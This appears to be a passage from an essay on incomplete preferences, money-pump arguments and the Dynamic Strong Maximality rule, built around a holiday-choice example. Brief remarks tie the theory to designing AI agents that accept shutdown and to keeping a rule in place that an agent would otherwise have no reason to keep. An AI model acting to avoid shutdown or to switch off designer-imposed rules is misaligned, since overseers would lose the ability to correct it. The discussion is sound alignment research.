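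Wentworth answered that the difficulty was uncertainty rather than shortsightedness. Agents can plan ahead and still not know which trades they will be offered, and he thought small decision trees hide this. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat a swap as a lottery. Suppose A scores 4 and 1, A+ scores 5 and 2, and swapping A for B gives the agent an even chance of being offered A+, which it would accept. The swap then has expected scores of 3 and 3. Neither A nor the swap beats the other, so the agent may keep A without following a dominated plan.

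One participant in the discussion objected that keeping A still looks like a mistake. Swapping gives the agent A+ if the offer comes, which is better than A, and B if it doesn't, which is no worse. But a general rule of preferring any lottery that is sometimes better and never worse would lead to a cycle, as Thornley shows. The agent would have to prefer:

1. B to a lottery between B− and A+;
2. this lottery to A;
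3. A to a lottery between A− and B+;
4. this second lottery to B.

At each step, the agent prefers one possible result and has a gap at the other.

Thornley concedes to Wentworth that an agent might let the gaps in its preferences be filled even though it gains nothing by it, and calls this a serious limitation. An agent usually has a reason to protect its existing preferences, because if they changed, it would start making choices that it now disprefers. Gaps don't seem to give it such a reason. If the holiday agent came to prefer A to B, it would start choosing A, but it doesn't currently prefer any available option to A.

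### Fitting a complete ranking and having one

The weighted-sum result still applies to an agent that plans ahead. If the agent can randomize, any undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum, so we could describe the agent as having a complete ranking. Petersen replies that this description gets the agent's preferences wrong, because the same ranking won't predict what the agent does in other situations.

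One of his examples has two choices in a row. The agent chooses between A and B+, and then between A+ and B, and it keeps both of the things it chooses. If a $50 bonus adds a point to each score and the scores of the two trips add up, its four plans are:

| Plan | Sea | Wildlife | Weight on the sea for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | 9 | 3 | 2/3 or more |
| B+, then A+ | 7 | 7 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
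| B+, then B | 3 | 9 | 1/3 or less |
| A, then B | 5 | 5 | none |

DSM permits the first three plans, so an observer who wants to predict what the agent might do has to allow for all three, which no single weight does. An observer who sees the agent take two safaris might decide that it cares mostly about wildlife, and one who sees it take two scuba trips might decide that it cares mostly about the sea, but each ranking rules out at least one plan that the agent could have followed.

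Another participant accepted this as a point about prediction but not as a reason to build an agent with gaps in its preferences. If a complete ranking could have produced whatever the agent ends up doing, why not build an agent with that ranking? The reply depends on whether the gaps have any lasting effect on what the agent does.

### Trammelling

Trammelling is the loss of an agent's freedom to pick either of two incomparable options as its choices accumulate. Petersen's Trammelling Concern is that if every choice under DSM removed a little of this freedom, the agent might eventually behave as if its preferences were complete.

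Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what is coming. A section of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written with Eric Chen, describes a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But it was free to go either way when it set out, and it has since lost only the chance to do both. Similarly, a DSM agent that has swapped A for B and then refuses A−, as it always meant to, is only following through on a plan.

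An unforeseen offer is different, because the agent never had a plan that covered it. When the extended version of DSM makes the agent refuse a surprise offer of A−, Petersen counts this as trammelling. Four results, all for trees without chance events, limit how far it can go:

- **Proposition 7.** If a surprise changes the agent's route through the tree but not the set of outcomes it can reach, the agent remains free to pick any outcome that it was free to pick before.
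- **Proposition 8.** If the agent's preferences are transitive, it remains free to choose among its current options whenever it has a gap between every two of them and prefers nothing else, whether available or not, to any of them.
- **Proposition 9.** Suppose that the options divide into "comparability classes", so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two from different classes. Then there are at least as many options among which its choice is guaranteed to stay free as there are classes.
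- **Proposition 10.** Whenever the best options from some number of classes are available together, the agent is free to choose among at least that many options. (The 2023 text also labels this result as a corollary.)

The proof of Proposition 9 uses the best option in each class. The agent doesn't prefer anything in the class to that option and can't compare the option with anything outside the class. So no offer the agent has turned down could have been better than that option.

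Suppose that the holiday agent's only options are A−, A, A+, B−, B and B+. They form two classes, with A+ and B+ as the best in each. The agent thinks that it is choosing between A and B, takes B, and then gets a surprise offer to swap it:

| Surprise offer | What the agent may do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A | swap or keep B | nothing it has seen beats A or B |
| A+ | swap or keep B | nothing it has seen beats A+ or B |
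| A− | keep B | it could have had A, which beats A− |

Only the last offer restricts the agent. If it is offered a choice between A+ and B+, it is free to take either, whatever happened before.

This guarantee is weak because, with two classes, it covers only two options, even if each class contains a thousand. The agent might often have to choose between lesser options as though it preferred one of them. Petersen says the question is whether gaps disappear "in a way that matters", which depends on the options and offers in a particular case.

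Propositions 9 and 10 also require comparability to be transitive, meaning that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. The six holidays above meet this condition, but they wouldn't with a bigger bonus. On the original scores, the agent prefers A plus $200 to both A and B, yet it can't compare A with B. The pizza committee also fails the condition, because it can compare sausage with both mushroom and anchovy but can't compare mushroom with anchovy. The results are therefore best suited to agents whose options come in separate kinds that no bonus makes comparable.

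Petersen adds three caveats. His argument about foreseen choices is conceptual rather than a formal proof, though he thinks sceptics can adapt the results about surprises to those cases. He hasn't covered surprises in trees that also involve chance. He also doesn't offer a full theory of how agents should choose when they haven't thought of every possibility, and says none exists even for agents with complete preferences. The abstract of his Oxford talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, describes the bound as a limit on how far the rule can make an agent's choices fit a complete ranking.

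### Does the agent complete its preferences at the start?

Wentworth thought that Petersen had defined the problem away and that DSM just "frontloads all the trammelling". As he understood it, the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit this plan. Not knowing in advance which plan it will pick doesn't change this.

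Petersen was asking which options the agent is permitted to choose. Under DSM, picking a plan doesn't change which plans were acceptable at the start, so the agent is no less free. Wentworth, however, said that for practical purposes he cared only about what the agent actually does. If it picks the safari and then works single-mindedly to get it, it matters little that it could have picked the scuba trip.

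Petersen replied that a choice between A, A+ and B shows the problem with Wentworth's description. The agent may take B, but this doesn't mean that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if offered the same three options again. He added that an agent with only one acceptable option has a reason to make that option more likely at the expense of the others, while an agent with several acceptable options doesn't mind which of them it gets and so has no reason to make one of them more likely at the expense of another. Petersen agreed that this isn't enough to make an AI agent accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

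Another participant pressed the objection using the sequence from A to B to A+. A DSM agent that foresees this sequence has to give up A for B, despite the preferential gap between them, so the prospect of A+ makes it reliably choose one incomparable option over another. Petersen answered that the agent can still end up with either A+ or B. Both are right, because a rule can dictate the steps towards an outcome while leaving the outcome itself open, and people sometimes care about the steps.

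### Looking for a gap in what the agent does

Wentworth then suggested a test that doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decisions. The tester offers the agent chances to pay to switch from one kind of outcome to another, in both directions, and chances to pay for improvements within each kind. If the agent refuses every switch but pays for the improvements, across enough different pairs of outcomes, no complete ranking can explain its behaviour. Wentworth said his main crux was whether a capable DSM agent can pass this test in a rich environment.

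In the holiday example, suppose an agent with the scuba trip refuses to pay $50 for a safari that comes with a $100 bonus, so it keeps A rather than take B+. Suppose also that, if it had the safari instead, it would refuse the matching offer and keep B rather than take A+. If its ranking were complete, the first refusal would mean that A is at least as good as B+ and therefore better than B. The second would mean that B is better than A, which contradicts the first. So the two refusals together reveal a gap in the ranking, as long as the agent also takes A+ over A and B+ over B.

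A DSM agent may make either refusal, but it can't make both if it foresees both choices and will keep both trips. Making both refusals would reveal the gap, but that is the plan "A, then B" from the earlier table, which is dominated because it scores 5 and 5 while "B+, then A+" scores 7 and 7. Letting a coin decide which of the two choices the agent will face doesn't change this, since taking the bonus each time still has the higher expected score on both functions.

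The weighted-sum result explains why. When an agent can randomize and judges lotteries by expected scores, every undominated plan fits some complete ranking, so watching the agent carry out one such plan can't reveal a gap. To find a gap, we need to know what the agent would do in separate situations. We could, for example, restart it and give it a different choice, or compare copies of it. This supports Wentworth's description of what happens within a plan. It also supports Petersen's claim that the agent has no fixed complete ranking, since the next plan may fit a different one.

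Petersen was wary of inferring preferences from behaviour. Indifference is hard to tell from a preferential gap, and a choice that involves chance also depends on the agent's beliefs, which the observer may not know. He therefore distinguished behaviour that reveals a gap, behaviour that reveals the absence of one, and behaviour that reveals neither. His own test was whether DSM permits more than one option, which requires knowing the agent's decision rule.

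Economists face a version of this problem when they study people. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, propose tests for cases where a researcher may see only some of the choices a person would make from the same menu. They apply the tests to three existing experiments to compare how well complete and incomplete preferences account for the data. An AI developer could in principle collect much better data by giving many copies of the same agent the same menu and recording how often they choose each option.

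## Whether options already turned down may guide a later choice

Suppose two agents with the same preferences each have to choose between the safari (B) and the scuba trip minus $50 (A−). The first has made no earlier choices. The second held the plain scuba trip (A) this morning and swapped it for B. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the rule from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the first agent may take either trip but the second must keep B. Thornley's rule gives the same result. The two sides first disagree here. Under Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, the same options are permissible for both agents because both can still reach the same two outcomes.

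The second agent is at the last node of the single-souring pump, where the trips have these scores:

| | Sea | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Safari (B) | 6 | 10 |
| Scuba minus $50 (A−) | 9 | 5 |
| Scuba (A), no longer available | 10 | 6 |

Each trip in the first two rows is better than the other in one respect, so comparing them doesn't show that either is a mistake. The loss is visible only when they are compared with the third row, because A beats A− on both scores but doesn't beat B. So the agent can tell which trip to avoid only if it considers one it can no longer have. A fixed habit of taking safaris would also keep it from choosing A−, but then it would be choosing as though it preferred safaris, and the gap in its preferences would make no difference to what it did.

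### The case for looking only ahead

The economist Peter Hammond thought an agent should judge its actions by their consequences alone. In 1988 he turned this into a requirement on plans. At any node, the agent should follow a plan if and only if it would pick that plan's result in a single choice among the results of all the plans still available. Separability is weaker, since it requires only that options no longer available make no difference to the choice.

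In the two-swap tree, Hammond's demand gives conflicting verdicts on A−. It rules out A− at the first node, where the corresponding single choice is among A, B and A−, but allows it at the second, where the choice is between B and A−. Hammond argued from this demand to expected utility theory, so on his view the preferences are at fault. A defender of gaps can instead keep the first verdict and drop the second, as DSM does. Both verdicts come from the idea that only consequences matter, so we can't use that idea to decide which one to drop.

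Bradley's *Pick the sugar* collects several other arguments for separability. Adam Elga finds it odd that an agent should face different requirements in the same decision when nothing in its current preferences explains the difference. Brian Hedden holds that what it is rational to do depends only on the agent's present mental state. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that if an agent cares about honouring its commitments, its preferences among outcomes should already reflect this.

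Hedden's claim seems compatible with DSM. An agent that remembers turning down A is in a different mental state from one that was never offered it, and "don't take less than you remember turning down" is a rule about the present. Excluding DSM also requires the stronger claim that preferences are the only part of the agent's mental state that counts. That claim is hardest to accept at a gap, where the agent's preferences don't determine its choice and it has to pick on some other basis.

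### Whether the lost option is a sunk cost

Gustafsson objects that counting A at the second node honours a sunk cost, a loss that nothing the agent does now can undo. The standard example is someone who has a non-refundable theatre ticket and would now rather stay at home, but goes anyway to avoid wasting the money. Going doesn't recover the money, and they also miss the evening at home they would have preferred.

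The holiday agent can't get A back either. But the theatregoer's mistake leaves them worse off because they act against what they now want. The agent doesn't do this when it keeps B, since it doesn't prefer A− to B. So even if the agent is making a mistake, it is no worse off by its present preferences. The objection has to be that A is no longer a *reason* to choose B over A−. That may be true, but the agent only needs some way of picking between them, and it can have one without thinking that losing A has made B any better.

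The economist Mark Machina tried to rebut the sunk-cost charge in 1989. Gustafsson replies that Machina showed only that what an agent chose earlier can affect how much its current options are worth to it. Eating a large lunch makes dinner less appealing, for instance, but having turned down other lunches does not.

### One treat and two children

Machina also gave an example in which a lost option does seem to matter. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to doing either. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. If the mother looked only ahead, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. But she now prefers to give the treat to Abigail because Benjamin has had his chance, and this seems perfectly rational.

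Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, since otherwise she wouldn't have wanted to toss the coin. "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are therefore different outcomes. Once we describe them that way, she can consider only the outcomes still available and give the treat to Abigail.

This reply needs a limit on how finely we may describe outcomes, because otherwise we could excuse any sequence of choices by redescribing its outcome. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He prefers this to a similar principle of John Broome's, which counts two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. If rationality ever required a preferential gap (neither preference nor indifference) between two very different outcomes, Broome's principle would wrongly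 count them as the same.

Gustafsson seems right about the mother, so the mother's case does little to justify the holiday agent in letting options it has turned down guide its choice. That agent cares about diving, animals and money, and A− gives it the same amount of each whether or not it could have had A.

### Two standards of success

A money-pump argument has to show that the agent will make the losing choices, and also that the result is bad by the agent's own lights. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the usual arguments equivocate about what "by its own lights" means. Gustafsson discusses a version that she published in 2020, which distinguishes two standards:

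- **Open prospects.** At each moment, the agent's aim is to bring about whichever available prospect it then prefers. This supports backward induction, because the agent will choose later by the preferences it has later.
- **Initial prospects.** The agent's aim is to do well by its preferences over everything that was open to it at the start. This explains why it is a failure to end up with less than it could have had.

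Neither standard supports both halves of the argument. An agent could adopt both standards, but Thoma points out that they can conflict if the agent's preferences violate Independence. Such an agent may prefer one branch at a later node even though at the start it preferred a plan that took the other.

Gustafsson finds this unconvincing. He thinks an agent whose preferences force it to violate one of the two standards is irrational, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show. He adds that the standards never conflict for agents that fit expected utility theory. His reply assumes that both standards bind the agent, but Thoma's objection was that nobody had given a single account of instrumental rationality on which they both do.

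Even if we grant that they do, the reply doesn't carry over to the holiday agent. If the agent keeps B at the last node, it prefers no option to B, whether available then or at the start. In the four-offer sequence, it meets both standards by refusing the first two offers and taking the free safari. So an agent that departs from expected utility theory only by having a gap of this kind can satisfy both standards at once. It might violate the second, but its preferences don't force it to.

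Thoma prefers a third standard, based on the agent's more basic desires for particular features of outcomes. On this standard, paying for nothing is usually a mistake, but the agent can avoid it by departing from its preferences at the crucial step. She concludes that the core requirements of decision theory bind only agents that want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. A DSM agent's disposition to choose between B and A− varies with what it has turned down, so an agent with this desire would have some reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. But Thoma doesn't think instrumental rationality requires anyone to have this desire.

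### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected separability in favour of resolute choice. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he derives the usual principles of rational preference from several plausible conditions on choice over time. He argues that these conditions can conflict, and that if they are weakened to avoid the conflict, the usual foundations no longer hold.

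One of McClennen's defences treats resolute choice as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves. Thoma objects that this fails whether the selves are separate agents or the same agent at different times. If they are separate, the later self never agreed to anything. It is in the position of a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked, and who wouldn't be irrational if he didn't return the favour. If they are the same agent, the new preferences replace the old ones, and no one is left to cooperate with.

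Thoma was writing about temptation, where the agent's preferences change. The holiday agent's preferences don't change, so the later self gives up nothing it prefers by keeping B. Gustafsson makes a related point when he rejects Hedden's comparison between money pumps and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose rationally both do worse than they could have done together. The players in that game want different things, whereas an agent's successive selves want the same things and know what the earlier ones did, so Gustafsson thinks they should have no trouble coordinating. He concludes that failures of coordination reflect badly on the agent's preferences, but DSM seems to be the kind of coordination he has in mind.

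According to Gustafsson, resolute choice seems plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He distinguishes six versions and argues that none of them answers the money-pump arguments.

Under the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about. David Gauthier defended the approach by arguing that carrying out the plan may still be better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that by then the agent's alternative is to abandon the plan, which it prefers.

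On the Revision Approach, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it wants to do what it planned. This would prevent the loss, but Gustafsson argues that if an agent can avoid a loss only by replacing its preferences, something was wrong with the original ones. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that the agent close a gap when the choice arrives, because a gap, in his sense, remains after the agent has compared the options.

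The Constraint Approach makes the agent unable to abandon its plan. Gustafsson objects that people who make plans can still break them. He also points out that binding oneself is an extra option. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, but if the decision tree includes only sailing untied, he can't choose to be tied. If we add the option of binding oneself to the tree, we can also attach a cost to it. If that cost is high enough, the agent won't bind itself and will face the original offers. The same argument applies to revising one's preferences.

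The next two approaches change what the agent cares about. On the Second-Order Approach, the agent has a further preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this preference belongs among its ordinary ones. The approach then becomes the Fine-Grained Approach, on which the agent cares about how it reached an outcome. For example, it might prefer the safari to "scuba minus $50, when I could have had scuba for free". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this history for its own sake. Paying for something is irrational if you could keep it for free, but not once you can no longer get it for free.

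### Letting the past break a tie

The sixth version, the Conservative Approach, comes from a 1995 work by Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent that has adopted a plan follows it unless it prefers not to. Most of the objections above don't apply, because the agent never acts against a preference, its preferences don't change, and it can still abandon the plan.

The approach doesn't help the professor with circular preferences, who will come to prefer the next contract and drop the plan. But it does help an agent with a gap in its preferences. If the holiday agent plans to keep the scuba trip (A), at offer 4 it will find that it doesn't prefer the safari minus $50 (B−) to A, so it will stick to the plan.

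DSM is a little more lenient than the Conservative Approach. If the agent refuses the first two offers because it plans to take the free safari, the Conservative Approach requires it to take the safari at offer 3, while DSM also allows it to change its mind and keep the scuba trip. DSM rules out an outcome only if the agent prefers something that was available at the start, whether or not the agent ever made a plan.

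Gustafsson accepts that a rule of this kind would block his argument if breaking it were irrational. He argues that it isn't, by asking what the agent could have against B− at offer 4:

1. When the agent adopted its plan, it didn't prefer the plan leading to A to the plan leading to B−.
2. Presumably, its only reason for not planning on B− was that it preferred B, the safari at no charge.
3. At offer 4, B is gone, so this reason no longer applies.
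4. The agent therefore has no reason to stick to its plan, and it isn't irrational to take B−.

Taking B− would make refusing the free safari at offer 3 look irrational. But Gustafsson doesn't think this affects what is rational at offer 4.

This seems right as far as it goes. Nothing the agent cares about at offer 4 favours A over B−, and having made a plan doesn't change that. The same reasoning also works against DSM, because DSM excludes B− by comparing it with B.

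But the argument shows only that the agent may abandon its plan, not that there is anything wrong with keeping to it. By Gustafsson's own principles, taking A at offer 4 isn't irrational either, since the agent doesn't prefer B−. So an agent that always follows the Conservative Approach does nothing irrational when it reaches the tie, and it still has the scuba trip and all its money.

Gustafsson can make this agent pay $50 at offer 1 only by claiming that it must guard against every later choice that wouldn't be irrational, even one it is certain it won't make. This much stronger claim doesn't follow from separability alone, since he also needs rational decomposition and future-choice independence.

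It also fits badly with what Rabinowicz seems to have had in mind. Gustafsson finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks breaking the rule is irrational, but Rabinowicz does stress that an agent can rationally *expect* to follow it. If the holiday agent has good grounds for expecting to keep A at offer 4, then by ordinary backward induction it has no reason to fear B− and no reason to pay. Gustafsson's objection therefore defeats the Conservative Approach as a requirement of rationality, but not as a policy that a rational agent could have and rely on.

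### The holiday puzzle

Seamus Bradley tries to show that rationality does favour such a policy. He starts with an example from Hedden. One box contains tickets for the scuba trip and another contains tickets for the safari. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box. You know all this in advance, and on Tuesday you remember where you put the money.

Suppose you put the $50 in the box with the safari. On Tuesday, you choose between the safari plus $50 (B+) and the plain scuba trip (A), and you have a gap between them. But if you take the scuba trip, you end up $50 worse off than if you had put the money in the scuba box. This is Hammond's example of the two soured trips with $50 added to every outcome.

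According to Bradley, the puzzle shows that these three claims can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- If you prefer no other available option to an option, you are permitted to choose it.
- You are not permitted to take the box without the money on Tuesday.

On Bradley's reading, Peterson and Elga would reject the first claim, and Hedden seems to reject the third. Bradley rejects the second, which says that maximality is sufficient for permission.

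Bradley keeps most of what made the second claim attractive. He accepts that you must choose an option you prefer to every other, that you may choose one that is at least as good as every other, and that you may not choose one if you prefer something else to it. These principles don't cover options that you can't rank against each other. The second claim does, and Bradley thinks we have no good reason to accept that part of it.

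Gustafsson's view is close to Bradley's. He too denies that preferences positively permit either option at a gap, though he adds that neither option is irrational. Bradley also gives an account of picking, as distinct from choosing, which Gustafsson does not. He thinks that any way of picking is as rational as any other when you are indifferent between two options, but that at a gap some ways are more rational than others, and that you should pick in line with the commitments you made through your earlier choices.

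A commitment, in this sense, differs from a plan because you can be committed to something you haven't thought about. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences, including ones they haven't worked out. Similarly, if you put the money in with the safari, you commit yourself to picking the safari on Tuesday, even if you never thought about Tuesday. This helps with Peterson's complaint that an appeal to plans can't explain what is wrong with taking the other box if you didn't know the second choice was coming.

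To explain how throwing away $50 can come to look acceptable, Bradley considers the different complete rankings that fit your preferences. Leaving ties aside, and assuming that the money doesn't change how the trips compare, there are four:

| Ranking, best first | Where it favours putting the $50 | What it favours on Tuesday if the $50 is with the safari |
|---|---|---|
| A+, B+, A, B | scuba | B+ |
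| A+, A, B+, B | scuba | A |
| B+, A+, B, A | safari | B+ |
| B+, B, A+, A | safari | B+ |

On Monday, all four rankings place A+ above A, so on every ranking you shouldn't end up with A. On Tuesday, A+ is no longer available. The second ranking favoured the scuba box all along, so A is now the highest option left on it. The rankings therefore no longer all rule out A, even though none of them has changed.

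One way to restore it is to adopt one of the rankings on Monday and stick to that ranking. Sarah Moss and Robert Williams have defended similar views. Such an agent is close to what Wentworth took a DSM agent to be, since it completes its preferences when it first chooses. Bradley objects that a choice about where to put $50 shouldn't change your attitudes so much, and that these views never let you take a compromise that is second best on every ranking and best on none.

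Bradley says his view is consistent with separability if separability applies only to choosing and not to picking. Gustafsson wouldn't accept this restriction, because he explicitly counts picking as a kind of choosing. On his version of the principle, turning down an option can't affect the rational status of what you pick either. So they still disagree, more specifically about whether separability applies to picking.

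Bradley's solution may also fail to preserve the claim he set out to keep, that taking the box without the money is impermissible. He leaves open how strongly rationality favours the option you ought to pick. He allows that it might give only a "lukewarm endorsement", that other considerations could override it, and that an occasional lapse might be acceptable. If so, taking the box without the money on one occasion may not be irrational, which is what Hedden and Gustafsson would say about that choice on its own.

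He defends the rule by arguing that agents who follow it do better, because they never end up with something they like less than what they could have had, unless their preferences change or were irrational to begin with. He leaves a general proof to future work. He compares the rule to regular exercise. You may have no strong reason to exercise on a given Tuesday, but you have reason to be someone who exercises regularly. This is a good argument for having the rule, but a weaker one for thinking that each departure from it is irrational, and Gustafsson's objection was about a single departure.

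### Rules that are safe without being required

An agent's designer can settle for less than Bradley wants. The designer only needs the agent not to take B− at offer 4, even if taking it wouldn't be irrational.

Gustafsson is explicit that he is asking whether violating the axioms is irrational, not whether preferences that fit them are useful or whether violating them is likely to turn out badly. Arif Ahmed had proposed that agents with circular preferences should "self-regulate" by avoiding, where possible, any option from which permissible later choices could lead to a result they would have rejected at the start. He argued that such agents avoid exploitation even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson replied that avoiding exploitation is irrelevant to whether circular preferences are irrational, and he also built a money pump involving chance that does exploit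 these agents. For a designer, though, what matters is whether the agent avoids exploitation.

Some of Gustafsson's other objections are also weaker here. He rejected the Constraint Approach because binding oneself is an extra option that the original tree doesn't contain. But a designer who builds in a rule before the broker arrives doesn't add an option to the tree. The agent faces the original tree and will keep to the rule.

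Planning without separability takes more computation. With separability, an agent can use dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards through a tree and solving each part once, however the agent got there. Without it, the right choice at a node may depend on the route, so the agent must give up this method, as Jaffray (2013) points out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* proposes forms of resolute choice that avoid dominated plans and remain computationally tractable. In trees without chance, a DSM agent should need little extra computation, because it needs only a list of the outcomes that were acceptable at the start.

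The agent may even have a reason to want such a rule. Suppose it can bind itself to DSM at no charge before the four offers begin. If it does, it will end up with A or B. If it doesn't and takes the precautions Gustafsson recommends, it will end up with A−. It prefers A to A− and doesn't prefer A− to B. So not binding itself would be irrational by Gustafsson's own precautionary backward induction.

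But the agent loses that reason once it has refused the free safari. Keeping the rule then means choosing A over B−, and the agent has no preference between them. If it could switch the rule off, it would have no reason, based on its preferences, to keep it on. So a designer who relies on such a rule has to make sure that it stays in place throughout the sequence.

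## Whether a losing sequence shows that one of its steps was irrational

Suppose the holiday agent has no protective rule. It swaps the scuba trip (A) for the safari (B), and the next day it swaps the safari for the scuba trip minus $50 (A−). Given decision-tree separability, the second swap wasn't irrational, so Gustafsson concludes that the first was. This is the second point on which the two sides disagree, because perhaps neither swap was irrational and the agent lost $50 without making a mistake at any moment.

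The inference needs several premises. Giving up any one of them changes where the fault lies when the agent makes both swaps:

| Premise given up | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| None | In the first swap, whether or not the second follows |
| Decision-tree separability | In the second swap, once the agent has made the first |
| Future-choice independence | In the first swap, but only if the second follows |
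| Rational decomposition | In the pair of swaps, but in neither swap alone |
| Irrationality of single sourings | Nowhere |

### What a ban on the pair could do

According to rational decomposition, an irrational sequence contains at least one irrational step, provided that the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. Gustafsson's reason, again, is that banning only the pair of swaps wouldn't guide the agent at either swap. He accepts that some requirements of rationality concern a stretch of time, but doubts that an agent can violate one without violating some requirement at a particular moment.

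A combination of acts can be forbidden even when each act is permitted. For example, someone can press either, both or neither of two switches. Pressing exactly one would be best, pressing neither would be worse, and pressing both would be worst. In fact they will press neither. If we judge each act by comparing it with not doing it, pressing the left switch is permitted, and so is pressing the right one, but pressing both is not. Gustafsson replies that this example works only if the person decides about both switches at once. If they have already pressed the left switch when they decide about the right one, pressing the right one is plainly the mistake.

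Gustafsson also considers Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who repeatedly accepts money for an imperceptible increase in pain and ends up in agony. He sets this case aside because it depends on circular preferences, which he has already argued are irrational.

The argument about guidance isn't decisive, because an agent can choose a plan at the outset, and a ban on making both swaps could guide that choice by ruling out "swap, then pay to swap back". The ban would not guide an agent that never plans, which may be enough for Gustafsson's argument.

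But even if rational decomposition is true, it implies only that an irrational sequence contains an irrational step. Someone who thinks neither swap was irrational can accept it and conclude that the sequence wasn't irrational either, even though it led to a loss. To infer from the loss that a step was irrational, Gustafsson also needs Broome's principle, the irrationality of single sourings, to establish that the sequence was irrational.

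### A different ranking at each step

The best-known counter-example to rational decomposition comes from Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value Relations Revisited*. As Gustafsson presents it, the agent is undecided between two complete rankings:

- B, then A, then A−;
- A, then A−, then B.

The agent has a gap between two options when its rankings disagree about them. It may swap A for B today because the first ranking favours B, and B for A− tomorrow because the second favours A−. But both rankings place A above A−, so making both swaps is irrational, even though, according to Rabinowicz, neither swap is irrational by itself.

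Gustafsson objects that the agent in this example is myopic. Rabinowicz suggested to him in correspondence that this could be fixed by making the agent highly but wrongly confident that it will keep B. The agent then looks ahead and still has a reason to think that the first swap is safe. Gustafsson answers that his argument about guidance still applies to the revised example, since the irrationality of the sequence never guides the agent away from completing it.

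The repair deserves more credit than this. Compare an orthodox agent that prefers B to A and A to A−. It swaps A for B, confident that it will keep B, and then takes A− by a slip. Nobody would blame the first swap. The slip was the mistake, because the agent preferred B to A−. Rabinowicz's agent also predicts its own choice wrongly, but by Gustafsson's lights its second swap isn't a mistake. If we excuse the first swap for the same reason as before, there is no faulty step left. That looks like a reason to doubt that the sequence was irrational at all, at least if the agent had good grounds for its prediction. (If it had none, its belief may have been irrational, and rational decomposition wouldn't apply.)

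### The cost of deciding one offer at a time

In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that money pumps and Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all) work against a logically competent agent only if it is "disunified", meaning that it decides about each offer separately. A unified agent would choose a whole path through the decision tree at the start and would never choose one sure to leave it worse off than another.

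Foresight alone doesn't make an agent unified. The professor with circular preferences can reason backwards and still lose money if the dean repeats every offer the professor refuses.

Rabinowicz concludes that such arguments support only the conditional advice that an agent should satisfy the requirement if it is going to make its decisions one at a time. People usually do, because settling a long series of choices in advance is difficult and sometimes impossible, so he thinks the advice is worth having. His examples concern probabilities and circular preferences rather than Completeness. By the same reasoning, the holiday agent should either fill the gaps in its preferences or settle on a path and keep to it.

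The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that money pumps show even this much. He argued that at the start an agent can predict its later choices but can't control them, so "refuse every offer" isn't one of its options, and it never chooses an option worse than another it has. On his view, the agent's loss is like a tax on its preferences, and changing them just to avoid the tax would be sour grapes.

Rabinowicz replied with a case in which the agent could settle the whole sequence at the start but doesn't. Levi answered that the agent would then be irrational simply for ignoring some of its options. Rabinowicz thinks this is far too demanding, since all of us ignore options almost all the time. He proposes a weaker condition, that an agent who considers a dominated action should also consider at least one of the available actions that dominate it.

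The holiday agent can satisfy this condition and still lose $50. Keeping A dominates making both swaps, but an agent that decides one offer at a time never considers "make both swaps". It considers "swap today", which keeping A doesn't dominate, because swapping today could end with the safari. So the agent can follow a dominated path without ever overlooking an option it should have considered. On Rabinowicz's view, the loss gives the agent a practical reason to change its preferences or its way of deciding, but doesn't prove that either was irrational.

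### Two bets that guarantee $5

The same problem arises for beliefs. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think this evidence supports no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range such as 10% to 80%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, ordinary probability theory seems to attribute to people richer and more determinate attitudes than is warranted.

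Elga offers such an agent two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other:

- Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming, and won't change its opinion of H in between. Its expected gains at the two ends of its range are:

| Bets accepted | If H is 10% likely | If H is 80% likely |
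|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 only | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet 2 only | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

On the natural view, the agent may refuse the first bet because it is unfavorable if H is 80% likely, and then refuse the second because it is unfavorable if H is 10% likely. But accepting both would have guaranteed it $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. An agent with an exact probability for H always does, since it accepts the first if H is less than 60% likely and the second if H is more than 40% likely.

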